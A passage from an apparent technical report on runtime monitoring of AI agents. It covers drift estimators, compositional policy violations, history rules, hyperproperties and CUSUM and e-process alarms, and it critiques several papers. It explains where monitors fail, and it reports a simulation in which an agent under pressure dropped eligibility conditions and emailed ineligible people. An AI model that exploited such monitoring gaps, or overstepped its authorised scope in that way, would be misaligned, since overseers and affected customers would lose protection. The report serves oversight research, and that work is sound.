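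His main premise is the *local observability assumption*. It requires *g* to depend only on violations that appear in individual actions, such as the use of a forbidden tool or delegation beyond a fixed depth (the number of times agents have handed a task on). The signal cannot depend on *A*<sub>0</sub> or on properties of the whole trace, such as the proportion of risky actions. He then states a *non-identifiability theorem*:

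*Under local observability, if A<sub>0</sub> contains some traces but not all of them, no function of g(τ) can determine whether τ belongs to A<sub>0</sub>.*

In the proof, Fernandez looks for two traces that both pass, one inside *A*<sub>0</sub> and one outside. Any function of *g* gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one. To find the one outside, he starts with any inadmissible trace and replaces each forbidden action with a safe one, so that the new trace passes. He argues that it is still inadmissible, because the original must have broken a constraint on the trace as a whole, such as a minimum share of safe tools.

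The theorem's statement does not guarantee that such a constraint exists, and without one the theorem is false. Suppose an agent has two actions, *read* and *delete*, and the operator authorises every trace that contains no deletion. Then *A*<sub>0</sub> contains some traces but not all, and the check looks only at individual actions. Yet a trace passes exactly when it is admissible, so *g* identifies *A*<sub>0</sub> perfectly. The replacement step also fails, because replacing the deletion in "read, delete" gives "read, read", which is admissible.

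Fernandez could reply that he describes *A*<sub>0</sub> elsewhere as depending on the whole trace. But the theorem then needs the premise that at least one admissible trace and at least one inadmissible trace pass the check. With that premise added, the conclusion follows immediately, because the two traces get the same verdict and only one is admissible.

Whether the premise holds for the bank depends on what the bank approved, which the theorem cannot determine. If it approved an assistant that recommends A to about half its customers, a month with 70% A is inadmissible even though every output passes. If it approved any mixture of A and B, that month is admissible and the verdicts are complete.

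Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the gap in *The Ineliminable Anchor* by stating the corresponding premise openly. If two possible runs of a system leave identical internal records, and the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Their example is a bibliography entry, which can look complete whether or not the cited work exists, so a checker has to search the literature. The result also applies to monitors that read every output, which is why the bank needs its record of the product committee's decisions as well as the full log.

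Fernandez's theorem also does not show how often verdicts are misleading. It requires only one pair of traces that a check fails to separate, so it applies even to a check that is right about every other trace. The argument from equal verdicts assumes a stronger condition, that old and new outputs all pass, and gives the exact chance of detection.

The scope of the local observability assumption is also uncertain. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement mechanism he knows of satisfies it. But his own *Agent Control Protocol* starts a cooldown after repeated denials, so at least one of its decisions depends on earlier events. He also acknowledges that the theorem might not apply to a check that could compare the trace with the approved distribution at each step. Such a check would contain a drift monitor, as this report uses the term.

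### Fernandez's estimator and experiments

Fernandez proposes to measure drift with an *Invariant Measurement Layer*. It stores a summary of the agent's behaviour at approval, never updates it, and combines three quantities into a score:

*D̂* = 0.40 *D*<sub>t</sub> + 0.35 *D*<sub>c</sub> + 0.25 *D*<sub>l</sub>

- *D*<sub>t</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current and approved distributions of tool use. It is 0 when they are identical and at most 1.
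- *D*<sub>c</sub> is the average risk of the agent's actions, using a risk score from 0 to 1 that someone has assigned to each tool.
- *D*<sub>l</sub> is the difference between the current and approved average delegation depth, divided by twice the approved standard deviation and capped at 1.

To reduce noise, each new score combines 15% of the latest raw value with 85% of the previous score.

Fernandez simulated an agent with six tools: two safe, two on the boundary and two risky. At approval, the agent used safe tools 75% of the time, boundary tools 20% and risky tools 5%. In the tool-drift scenario, these shares moved gradually to 15%, 75% and 10%. In the delegation scenario, delegation depth rose from 1 to 5 while tool use stayed about the same. In the context scenario, meant to represent a change in the agent's prompt, the shares moved to 20%, 60% and 20%. He ran each scenario once for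 300 steps and once for 1,000, starting the drift at step 50.

He also sent events through n8n, a workflow automation tool, and ran an agent in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In place of a language model, the agent used a stand-in that selected tools according to set probabilities. The table shows when the score first crossed the alarm threshold.

| Experiment | Threshold | Step of first crossing | Steps after drift began |
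|---|---|---|---|
| Tool drift, 300 steps | 0.20 | 256 | 206 |
| Delegation drift, 300 steps | 0.20 | 130 | 80 |
| Context drift, 300 steps | 0.20 | 258 | 208 |
| Tool drift, 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 794 | 744 |
| Delegation drift, 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 336 | 286 |
| Context drift, 1,000 steps | 0.20 | 802 | 752 |
| n8n | 0.30 | 59 | 9 |
| LangGraph, average of six runs | 0.20 | 176 | 126 |

Fernandez's abstract reports detection within 9 to 258 steps of the start of drift, but 258 is the step at which drift was detected, and the delay was 208 steps. The range also leaves out the 1,000-step runs, in which the longest delay was 752 steps. Those runs ended with nearly the same scores as the shorter ones, so the simulation probably spread the same total change over more steps. The 9-step result isn't directly comparable with the others because it used a higher threshold.

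Enforcement recorded no violations in any experiment, but the simulations could not have produced one. The check looked for two forbidden tools, and neither was among the six the agent could use. It also limited delegation depth to 10, but the depth never exceeded 5. These results therefore illustrate the argument from equal verdicts but are not independent evidence for it.

The detection results are harder to interpret because Fernandez does not report how often an unchanged agent would trigger a false alarm. The risk term does not subtract the risk of approved behaviour, so an agent that behaves exactly as approved still scores about 0.08. In the tool-drift run, the score was 0.15 over the 50 steps before the drift and 0.22 over the last 50 steps, after most of the agent's choices had moved to boundary tools. The alarm threshold was 0.20.

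He also compares the delays with a theoretical upper bound, which depends on how fast the score rises, a rate he estimated from the same runs. For tool and context drift in the 300-step runs, the bound fell at steps 303 and 309, after the runs had ended, so any crossing would have satisfied it.

Finally, he compared the estimator with a detector that uses the agent's own recent behaviour as its reference. During tool drift, the detector's score peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as drifted behaviour entered the reference. Fernandez takes this as a reason to keep the baseline fixed. The detector's score was still above the estimator's final score of 0.217, but the two scores measure different things and he reports no alarm times for the detector, so the experiment doesn't show which would have alerted the operator sooner.

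## Rules that look at the history of a case

The bank's check keeps no record of a recommendation after evaluating it. An engineer could change it to store earlier steps or outputs and use them when evaluating a new output. A rule that needs such a record is a *history rule*. A program can still apply a history rule synchronously, and so stop an output that is acceptable on its own but breaks the policy in combination with earlier steps or outputs.

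Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of an AI agent that buys office supplies. Without approval, it may not spend more than $100 on one purchase, and its total for the day may not exceed $250. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, but together they come to $270.

| Purchase | Price | Within $100? | Total for the day | Within $250? |
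|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90 | Yes | $90 | Yes |
| Second | $90 | Yes | $180 | Yes |
| Third | $90 | Yes | $270 | No |

A check that uses only the price of each purchase approves all three. To enforce the daily limit, the program has to store one number, the total it has released since midnight. Before the third purchase, it adds $90 to $180, gets $270, which is over the limit, and blocks the purchase before the company spends the money.

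The total has to include purchases from every account the agent uses. If the agent buys through two accounts and the program keeps a separate total for each, it may record $180 and $90 and miss the breach. The program also has to handle purchases one at a time. Suppose the agent proposes its second and third purchases at the same moment. If the program reads the total for both before updating it, each purchase will appear to bring the total to $180, and both will pass.

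### Four ways for acceptable steps to break a policy

Kurady and colleagues use the term *compositional policy violation* for a case in which every step satisfies the rule applied to it but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. They describe four types, each with its own repair.

| Type | How the breach happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | Small amounts add up to more than a limit that no step checks | Add a rule for the total |
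| Threshold laundering | A step checks an amount against a limit, and the amount grows afterwards | Apply the same rule again to the final amount |
| Authority creep | Several steps each remove an item from a count that decides who must review the case | Recount from the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Successive summaries leave out facts that the reviewer needs | Decide again from the original documents |

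The paper's example of threshold laundering comes from commercial insurance. An underwriting manager must review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years before the insurer offers a quote. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account goes to an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim from the same period, which brings the total to $285,000. The step that applies the limit has already run, and the step that reads the new claim has no rule about limits. The insurer issues the quote without a manager's review.

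The insurer could check the limit last. Kurady and colleagues accept that this works for a single amount, but argue that it doesn't work in general because different amounts become final at different steps, and because a check that looks back across steps is already a check on the whole case. But if the account record always holds the current total, a program with no memory of its own can read the total of $285,000 just before the quote and apply the rule. So whether a rule needs the history of a case depends on how much of that history the current record preserves.

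Authority creep is harder to repair. In another insurance example, an account with three or more "material exceptions" must go to a more senior person. A program finds four: an expired certificate, one address reported as two locations, an unclassified earlier loss and a discrepancy in floor area. One component treats the two locations as one property, another matches the loss to a claim already on file, and a third classes the floor-area discrepancy as immaterial. The program that decides whether to escalate the account then receives a count of one, which is below the threshold. No single component caused this, because removing any one exception would have left three, which still requires escalation.

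Kurady and colleagues count a change as authority creep only when a component has made a judgement call, choosing between two or more reasonable interpretations. Correcting an error does not count. Their own example may not meet this test. Matching a loss to a claim already on file looks like removing a duplicate, and merging two entries for one property looks like a correction. If both were corrections, the true count was at most two and the account never needed escalation. A program that recounts from the original evidence has to settle the same questions. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that if it relies on a language model similar to the one that made the first judgement, the two may simply agree.

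In one example of context collapse, an insurance application contains five facts that bear on the decision, but after several rounds of summarizing, the underwriter sees only one. A $180,000 loss "under investigation" also becomes simply a $180,000 loss. Each checker compares a summary with the document it was made from, but nobody compares the last summary with the application. Fixing this means deciding again from the original documents, which can cost almost as much as making the decision without automation.

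Kurady and colleagues propose a detector that records every event, reconstructs the case and applies the policy to the whole case. They report no test of the detector and no estimate of how often such violations occur, and all the cases and amounts in their paper are illustrations. They do point out that any such detector requires components to mark the exceptions they dismiss instead of deleting them, because no later program can recount deleted exceptions.

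### How much history a check must keep

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives history rules a general form. Before an agent takes a step, a program evaluates a function for each policy *j*:

π<sub>*j*</sub>(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* is the list of steps it has completed in the current task, *s*\* is the step it proposes to take, and Σ contains facts shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result. A rule about a single output is a special case that ignores *P* and Σ.

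One rule in the paper returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes to send something outside the organisation and *P* contains no human approval. Another keeps a financial firm's advisers and traders from sharing confidential information. This rule needs Σ because an advisory agent may read about a pending deal and then pass a task to a trading agent, and the problem isn't visible in either agent's own list of steps.

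The program combines the results of all the rules into one score:

*v* = 1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − π<sub>*j*</sub>)

The paper describes *v* as the probability of at least one violation, which is correct only if violations of different rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a score of about 0.65, so the program might block a step that no rule would block alone. The paper notes this effect and reports that its example implementation treats the scores as measures of severity, because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. Neither problem affects rules that return only 0 or 1, which will probably be the large majority, according to the paper.

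A program can apply these rules without rereading the whole of *P* at every step by keeping a few values that summarise what the rules need, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. The time needed for each update doesn't grow as the task gets longer.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses a *finite-state machine* for each rule, which is a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when particular events occur. In the paper's example, a machine starts idle and moves to "pending approval" when an agent calls the tool that transfers money. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the transfer. Otherwise it can report a violation. Unless some other component holds the transfer during those 60 seconds, the money will already have been sent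 when the machine reports the violation.

MI9 reports that its machines use a bounded amount of memory, and that the time to process an event grows in proportion to the number of active rules. It doesn't report how much memory they used, but the minimum is small. A machine with ten states needs four bits to record which state it is in. A hundred such rules for each of 10,000 agents would need 500 kilobytes, plus space for timers and identifiers. The $250 daily limit needs 25,002 states, one for each total from zero to $250 in whole cents and one for anything higher, so recording the current state takes 15 bits.

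To check that every refund matches an earlier payment, a program has to remember every payment that customers could still ask to have refunded. If that list can grow without limit, no fixed number of states is enough. MI9's rules usually cover fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them.

The program must also keep its memory long enough. MI9 keeps separate machines for each agent and deletes them when the agent's session ends. If engineers applied a daily spending limit this way, the purchasing agent could spend $250 in the morning, start a new session and spend another $250 in the afternoon. To count both amounts, they would have to store the total with the budget instead of the session.

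Events can also reach MI9 late or out of order. It waits briefly to put them in order, and processes any that arrive after the wait as they come. Wang and colleagues say that this may make MI9 miss violations but never report a false one. Their transfer example seems to contradict this. If a manager approves after 50 seconds but the message arrives after both the deadline and the waiting period, MI9 will report a violation that didn't happen.

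According to the MI9 paper, the system detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 invented scenarios, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. This is weak evidence for history rules. Gemini models generated the scenarios and the governance logs, then scored the results. The scores also cover MI9 as a whole, which includes five other components. Most of the scenarios that contained an attack involved prompt injection, model inversion, data poisoning or similar techniques. Only nine were labeled as privilege escalation, where an agent gains permissions it shouldn't have.

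### Approvals that no longer fit the case

A rule that only requires a human approval somewhere in the history is met no matter what the person approved. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800. Before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The history still contains an approval that was valid when the agent gave it.

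Bhadane and colleagues point out that comparing the amount with the limit just before payment would catch this increase. Their other main example does need a record of the past. A senior underwriter approves an $8.2 million property account after reviewing three exceptions, and an inspector then reports a fourth. A program that checks only for approval from a sufficiently senior person will still pass the account. To catch the problem, the program has to compare the three exceptions the underwriter reviewed with the four that now exist.

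The design stores every fact and rule version that an approval depends on. If any of these changes, the program marks the approval as out of date and evaluates the case again. The approval stays out of date even if the fact later returns to its original value. The program makes a final comparison immediately before the action, and no new information may enter the record between that comparison and the action. These precautions cover only actions that pass through the program and changes that have reached its record.

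Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they had written themselves. In 15 of them, a later event invalidated an approval. The design identified all 15, holding 14 actions in time and reversing the effects of the other. The alternative identified none, but the researchers had built it never to recheck an approval. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the design is better than a program that applies the current policy just before each action.

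The test is more informative about the extra review and delays the program causes. The number of proposed actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. The program also held up one case unnecessarily because the amount had changed, though it was still within the same person's authority. Such delays depend on which facts the program treats as relevant. When any change to a case cancelled its approval, five cases full of irrelevant events produced 74 repeat decisions, but they produced none when the program tracked only the relevant facts. However, the researchers had specified those facts themselves. If an insurer leaves a relevant fact off its list, it will keep relying on an approval after a change in that fact has made the approval invalid.

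### Acceptable emails to the wrong people

Missing history and missing context can look the same to an outside observer. In Voroshilov's simulation of an asset manager, every email was well formed and reported the client's returns correctly, even in the run where the agent emailed 220 people, only 14 of whom were eligible.

To be eligible, people had to be existing clients, be professional investors and have consented to marketing. The agent had to search the contact database to find them, so its searches showed whom it was considering. Under pressure from the manager, it dropped at least one condition from a search in all 15 runs where its instructions stated them, including the 11 in which it wrote to nobody ineligible. (The abstract says that it wrote to ineligible people in two runs, not four, but that is the result for a shorter series of messages from the manager.)

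Voroshilov's own results suggest that the breach can be detected without looking at the sequence of searches, although he argues that it is visible only there. In one version of the experiment, the instructions didn't state the conditions and the agent could search freely, but a program compared the recipients with the authorised audience before each email went out. The agent broadened its searches in all 15 runs and tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run. The program blocked every attempt using only the proposed recipients and the firm's records.

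A check that also covered the searches could have intervened sooner. When the search tool blocked any query outside the authorised audience, the agent never retrieved the ineligible contacts. Runs with the full set of controls took 19 to 25 steps, compared with 38 to 51 when only the check before sending could stop the agent. In two of the slower runs, the agent contacted nobody, not even the people it was supposed to.

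The check must test all three conditions, because the agent didn't always drop the same one. With one version of the database, it ignored investor status but still required consent. It ignored consent with another version, where ignoring investor status would have added only 11 people. The check also needs reliable records. Even without pressure from the manager, about 10% of recipients could not be shown to be eligible, because some people appeared twice in the database with conflicting details.

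Voroshilov calls the study an existence proof, and it can't show how often real firms have this problem. He wrote the manager's messages, judged the breaches himself and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The abstract says that 94% of the 220 recipients had no demonstrable consent, but his detailed results give 131 people, or 60%. The 94% figure matches the share who failed at least one of the three conditions.

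### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Computer scientists have a general account of which history rules a program can enforce. They also call a complete trace a *run*. Everything the purchasing agent buys in a day is one example. A *trace property* is a set of permitted runs, so a rule of this kind judges each run by itself. Some trace properties are also *safety properties*:

*A trace property is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make permitted.*

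The $250 daily spending limit is a safety property, because once the agent has spent $270, no later purchase can bring the day's total back under the limit. "Every claim eventually receives a reply" is not a safety property, because a reply could still come however long the customer has waited. The rule becomes one if it sets a deadline, as in "Every claim receives a reply within 30 days", because a claim still unanswered at the end of the thirtieth day has permanently broken it.

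Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches one run and can only let it continue or stop it can enforce only safety properties. To enforce a rule, the monitor must stop every forbidden run and leave every permitted run alone. Whenever it stops a run, it has seen only the beginning. If that beginning had a permitted continuation, the monitor would also stop a permitted run. Every forbidden run must therefore have a beginning with no permitted continuation, which is the definition of a safety property.

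As with the monitors of Amer and colleagues, a program can enforce a safety property only if it can detect a forbidden beginning in time to stop it. Monitors that can insert or replace steps, as the SOCpilot checker does, can enforce some additional rules.

### Rules that compare runs

Suppose the bank requires its assistant to recommend the same account to any two customers who give the same answers. If the assistant recommends account A to one customer and account B to another who gave identical answers, it breaks the rule. But an assistant that always recommended A for those answers would comply, and so would one that always recommended B. A monitor that judges each conversation alone must therefore pass both conversations.

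Michael Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* in 2008 for rules about a system's runs taken together. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) gives the usual definitions, in which a trace property is a set of runs and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all runs it can produce is one of those sets. The hyperproperty for the bank's rule contains {*a*} and {*b*} but not {*a*, *b*}.

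Many hyperproperties come from computer security. Noninterference, for example, requires that ordinary users see the same things they would see if privileged users had entered nothing. In *A temporal logic of security*, Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) developed a formal language for such rules because the standard language for describing the order of events could refer to only one run at a time.

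The bank can monitor its equal-treatment rule by storing earlier conversations and comparing each new recommendation with them. A breach is certain once two matching customers receive different answers. But for some hyperproperties, stored conversations can never provide a verdict. Suppose the bank wants to prevent refusals from revealing that a customer is under investigation for fraud. It requires every refusal to such a customer to match, word for word, a refusal that someone not under investigation also receives. The monitor can never confirm a breach or compliance, because a missing match may appear later and a later refusal may have no match. Chalupa and colleagues show that a monitor can sometimes reach a verdict if it receives a program that constructs the possible runs. If the bank could list every refusal that a customer not under investigation might receive, the monitor could search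 the list instead of waiting for a match.

Enforcing a hyperproperty is harder than detecting a breach. Once the assistant recommends A to one customer, the equal-treatment rule requires it to recommend A to every later customer who gives the same answers. A program that enforces several such rules must therefore consider future customers before it releases the first reply. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) proved in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* that no algorithm can solve the enforcement problem in general when runs arrive one after another with no known limit on their number. They give algorithms for restricted cases, including rules whose breaches become final after a finite number of steps.

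### Where drift fits

Drift also concerns many runs, but a hyperproperty in this basic form cannot express it. At approval, the bank's assistant could recommend A or B to any customer. After it has drifted to recommending A 70% of the time, it can still recommend either. The probabilities of the runs have changed, but the set of possible runs has not, so the assistant satisfies the same hyperproperties as before. Theorists can add probabilities to their description of a system, but the bank sees only recommendations and has to estimate the probabilities from them.

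The bank could instead treat a whole month of recommendations as a single run and limit the number of As. If the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a month, a limit of 550 is a safety property, and a program can enforce it with one counter. But the limit doesn't correct the assistant. If the assistant has drifted to recommending A 70% of the time, it will reach the limit after about 786 customers, and the program must then block every further recommendation of A. If the assistant recommends B instead, the remaining 214 customers will all receive B, including about 150 who would otherwise have been recommended A, some of whom may need instant access to their money.

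The month would end with A at 55%, so someone who looked only at the total would see a small change. The drift would be much clearer in the recommendations the assistant proposed before the program intervened. The bank would have to record those separately and test them with a statistical alarm.

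## How monitoring over time detects drift

A statistical alarm for the bank would check the assistant's proposed recommendations in order and warn someone when A became too common. To build one, an engineer chooses which feature of the outputs to measure and which outputs to sample. A program then computes a *statistic*, a number that summarises how far the sample departs from the baseline, and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms.

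### From outputs to an alarm

A count of As won't reveal a change in how the assistant describes fees, so the bank may want to measure several features. But each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten monitors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is up to 10%. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe a monitor that tracks an AI agent's transaction outcomes and tool calls separately, and requires stronger evidence for each alarm to limit the combined false-alarm rate. They intend it to run alongside checks that judge each request alone, but have not yet measured how well it works.

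The bank can count every recommendation because counting them with a program takes little effort. If a person had to read the conversations instead, the bank might sample one in ten at random. A monitor that needs 260 readings to raise an alarm would then take 2,600 conversations to do so.

The engineer also has to draw the old and new samples in the same way. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested drift monitors on a table of about 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. One monitor compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each later batch, one column at a time. It raised an alarm for every batch, with or without drift. Two of the columns held identifiers, which differed more between the samples than the column that contained the drift did. Pullu and colleagues have not yet established whether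 the uneven sampling or the huge number of distinct identifiers caused the constant alarms.

### Comparing two periods

One common statistic compares the outputs in a recent *window*, such as the last 1,000 recommendations, with the baseline. Let *P* be the baseline distribution, *Q* the distribution in the window, and *M* the average of the two. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] + ½ Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *Q*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>[*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)]

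Fernandez's estimator applies this measure to an agent's choice of tools. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 only when the distributions share no outputs. Each of the two sums is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which Marín and Chaudhary use on its own. Engineers who compare *Q* directly with *P* this way have to adjust the formula, because it becomes infinite if the system produces something that never occurred in the baseline. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids this because *M* includes the outputs of both periods.

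If A's share rises from 50% to 70%, *M* is 60% A and 40% B, and the divergence is about 0.030. If the share rises only to 55%, the divergence is about 0.0018. But an assistant that has not changed will also score about 0.0018 on average in windows of 100 recommendations, because small samples rarely split evenly. The threshold therefore has to depend on the window size. When the assistant has not changed, about one window in 20 exceeds 0.007 if windows hold 100 recommendations, or 0.0007 if they hold 1,000.

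Longer windows are less noisy but can hide recent changes. If A's share jumps from 50% to 70% for the last 100 recommendations in a window of 1,000, its share of the whole window is only about 52%. The divergence also doesn't show direction, so a rise to 70% gives the same score as a fall to 30%.

### Accumulating evidence with a CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a way around the choice of window in 1954. His *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one output to the next and discards it when it points the wrong way:

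*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + ln[*p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)])

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the latest output, *p*<sub>0</sub> is its probability under the baseline, and *p*<sub>1</sub> is its probability after the change the engineer wants to detect. The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*.

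Suppose the bank wants to detect a rise in A's share from 50% to 55%. Each recommendation of A adds ln(0.55/0.50), or about 0.095, to a running sum, and each recommendation of B adds ln(0.45/0.50), or about −0.105. If the sum would fall below zero, the program resets it to zero. While the assistant still splits evenly, the sum falls by about 0.005 per conversation on average, so it stays near zero most of the time. After A's share rises to 55%, the sum climbs by about 0.005 per conversation on average.

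The bank sets the threshold at 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000, which guarantees an average of at least 10,000 conversations before a false alarm. An imaginary betting game shows why. A new gambler arrives with £1 before each conversation and stakes everything on every recommendation from then on. An A multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 and a B by 0.9. If A and B are equally likely, the game is fair, so after *n* conversations the gamblers together hold, on average, the £*n* they brought. The CUSUM is the logarithm of the richest gambler's money, or zero if nobody has more than £1, so it reaches 9.21 when one gambler has £10,000. Since the game is fair, the gamblers must on average have brought at least £10,000 between them by then. One gambler arrives per conversation with £1, so this takes at least 10,000 conversations on average.

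Dividing the threshold by the average climb per conversation gives the approximate detection delay:

| A's share after the change | Average step per conversation | Approximate delay in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | −0.001 | No reliable detection |
| 55% | +0.005 | 1,840 |
| 58% | +0.011 | 840 |
| 70% | +0.035 | 260 |

At 1,000 conversations a month, the bank would notice a move to 70% in about eight days and a move to 55% in nearly two months. It would probably never notice a move to 52%, because the sum tends to fall when the share is below about 52.5%. The engineer in effect sets this break-even point by choosing which change to tune for.

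The guarantee is very conservative. By a closer approximation, the true average is near two million conversations between false alarms. The bank could lower the threshold to about 4 and still go roughly 10,000 conversations between false alarms. It would then detect a move to 55% sooner, after about 800 conversations. To detect a fall in A's share as well, the bank would run a second CUSUM with A and B exchanged. Both CUSUMs would then need a threshold of about 9.9 to keep the original guarantee.

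These figures assume that the conversations are independent and that the true baseline is exactly 50%. If news of a bank failure prompts hundreds of customers to ask about quick withdrawals on the same day, a long run of As may set off the alarm. As with simple counts, the bank can reduce this problem by monitoring each kind of customer separately.

### A CUSUM on fairness gaps

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to the gap between groups in how often a model gives them a positive prediction. In each of eight evaluations, in areas such as lending, criminal justice and healthcare, Narla trained two or three models and adjusted their decision thresholds to shrink this gap. Narla then simulated drift by steadily widening the gap until it had moved 60% of the way back to its original size. Each observation added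 the gap minus 0.11 to the sum, and an alarm sounded when the sum passed 0.1.

| Pairs of model and evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| 9 | Alarm within two observations of deployment |
| 5 | Alarm seven or eight observations after the simulated drift began |
| 7 | No alarm |

The nine early alarms occurred because the adjustment had never brought the gap below 0.1, the level that Narla treats as acceptable, and not because of drift. This CUSUM measures departures from a fixed limit instead of from the model's own baseline, so it also detects faults that were present from the start. That is useful to an operator, but only five of the 14 alarms detected a change, and all five came from models trained on the same law-school data.

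In six of the seven cases where the monitor raised no alarm, it was correct, because the gap never reached 0.1. In the seventh, the gap rose to about 0.13, which added only 0.02 per observation to the sum, and the simulation ended before the sum reached the threshold. About five more observations at that level would have triggered an alarm. Narla calls the monitor a proof of concept and says the study observed no drift in production.

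### Repeated tests and false alarms

Instead of a CUSUM, the bank might run an ordinary significance test on each week's recommendations, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, an assistant that never changed would have a 93% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The 5% figure holds for a single test on an amount of data fixed in advance. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that anyone who keeps repeating such a test on an endless stream of data will eventually get a false alarm.

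*Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to detect changes in scoring when one language model scores another's outputs. One of its monitors applied a 5% test to a rolling window after every new observation, which the paper calls the industry standard. On streams with no drift, this monitor raised false alarms 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another. On streams with drift, it often seemed to detect the change quickly, but in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second, it raised the alarm before the change happened. A short detection delay therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

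An *anytime-valid* test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often the analyst checks the results. Many such tests use an *e-process*. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) defines this as a quantity that is never negative and that, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the analyst decides to stop. For the bank, the null hypothesis is that the assistant still splits evenly, and the first gambler's money is an e-process.

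To limit the chance of a false alarm to *α*, the analyst raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/*α*, which is £20 for a 5% limit. In a fair game, gamblers who each start with £1 and plan to stop at £20 can't finish with more than £1 on average, so no more than one in 20 can expect to reach £20. This is Ville's inequality. The bank could therefore check the e-process after every conversation for ten years and still have at most a 5% chance of ever seeing a false alarm. A CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits how often false alarms occur but is certain to produce one eventually.

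The stronger promise can delay detection. If the assistant drifts to 55% from the first conversation, the gambler needs about 600 conversations to reach £20. If it drifts after 2,000 normal conversations, the gambler will typically have lost almost all the money by then and will need about 2,600 more conversations. The CUSUM doesn't have this problem because new gamblers keep arriving. The bank can get some of the same benefit by splitting the first £1 among gamblers who start on different dates, since a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process.

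Farran's PITMonitor uses such an average, called a mixture, to detect when a model's stated probabilities stop matching what happens. On a standard set of simulated drifts, it detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but it took much longer to detect local drift, which affects only some kinds of input.

The gambler can also lose by betting on the wrong change. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which the true share is 55% but the analyst bets on 80%. At the bank, an A would then multiply the gambler's money by 1.6 and a B by 0.4. The money would shrink by about 14% per conversation in the long run, so the monitor would probably never raise an alarm even though the share had changed.

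### Anytime-valid tests on language-model systems

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes a test in which the gambler can learn from experience. The classifiers in the study score prompts according to how likely they are to be harmful. After each score *T*<sub>*t*</sub>, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

1 + *λ*<sub>*t*</sub>(*T*<sub>*t*</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>)

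Here *μ*<sub>0</sub> is the average score before any change, and *λ*<sub>*t*</sub> sets the size of the bet. If the bank counts A as 1 and B as 0, with *μ*<sub>0</sub> at 0.5 and *λ* at 0.2, the formula gives the multipliers 1.1 and 0.9. The gambler may change *λ* at every step, and the game stays fair as long as each bet depends only on earlier observations.

Ville's inequality applies only if *μ*<sub>0</sub> is the true average, and Leong had to estimate it from 500 scores. The bank would have the same problem. If its assistant recommended A 51% of the time at approval and the bank recorded 50%, a gambler who learned to bet well would eventually trigger an alarm even without any drift.

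For the main experiment, Leong used a simpler monitor that compares a sliding window of scores with a fixed reference. It measures the difference by the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. This monitor has no anytime guarantee, so Leong set its alarm threshold by running it on 50 streams without a change. In 86.8% of 800 simulated combinations of classifier, change, window size and random seed, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching unchanged stream. With windows of 100 prompts, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

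These changes were large and deliberate. Leong mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the monitor was detecting a change in what users sent. The experiment did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. The threshold depended heavily on the traffic used to set it. With more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

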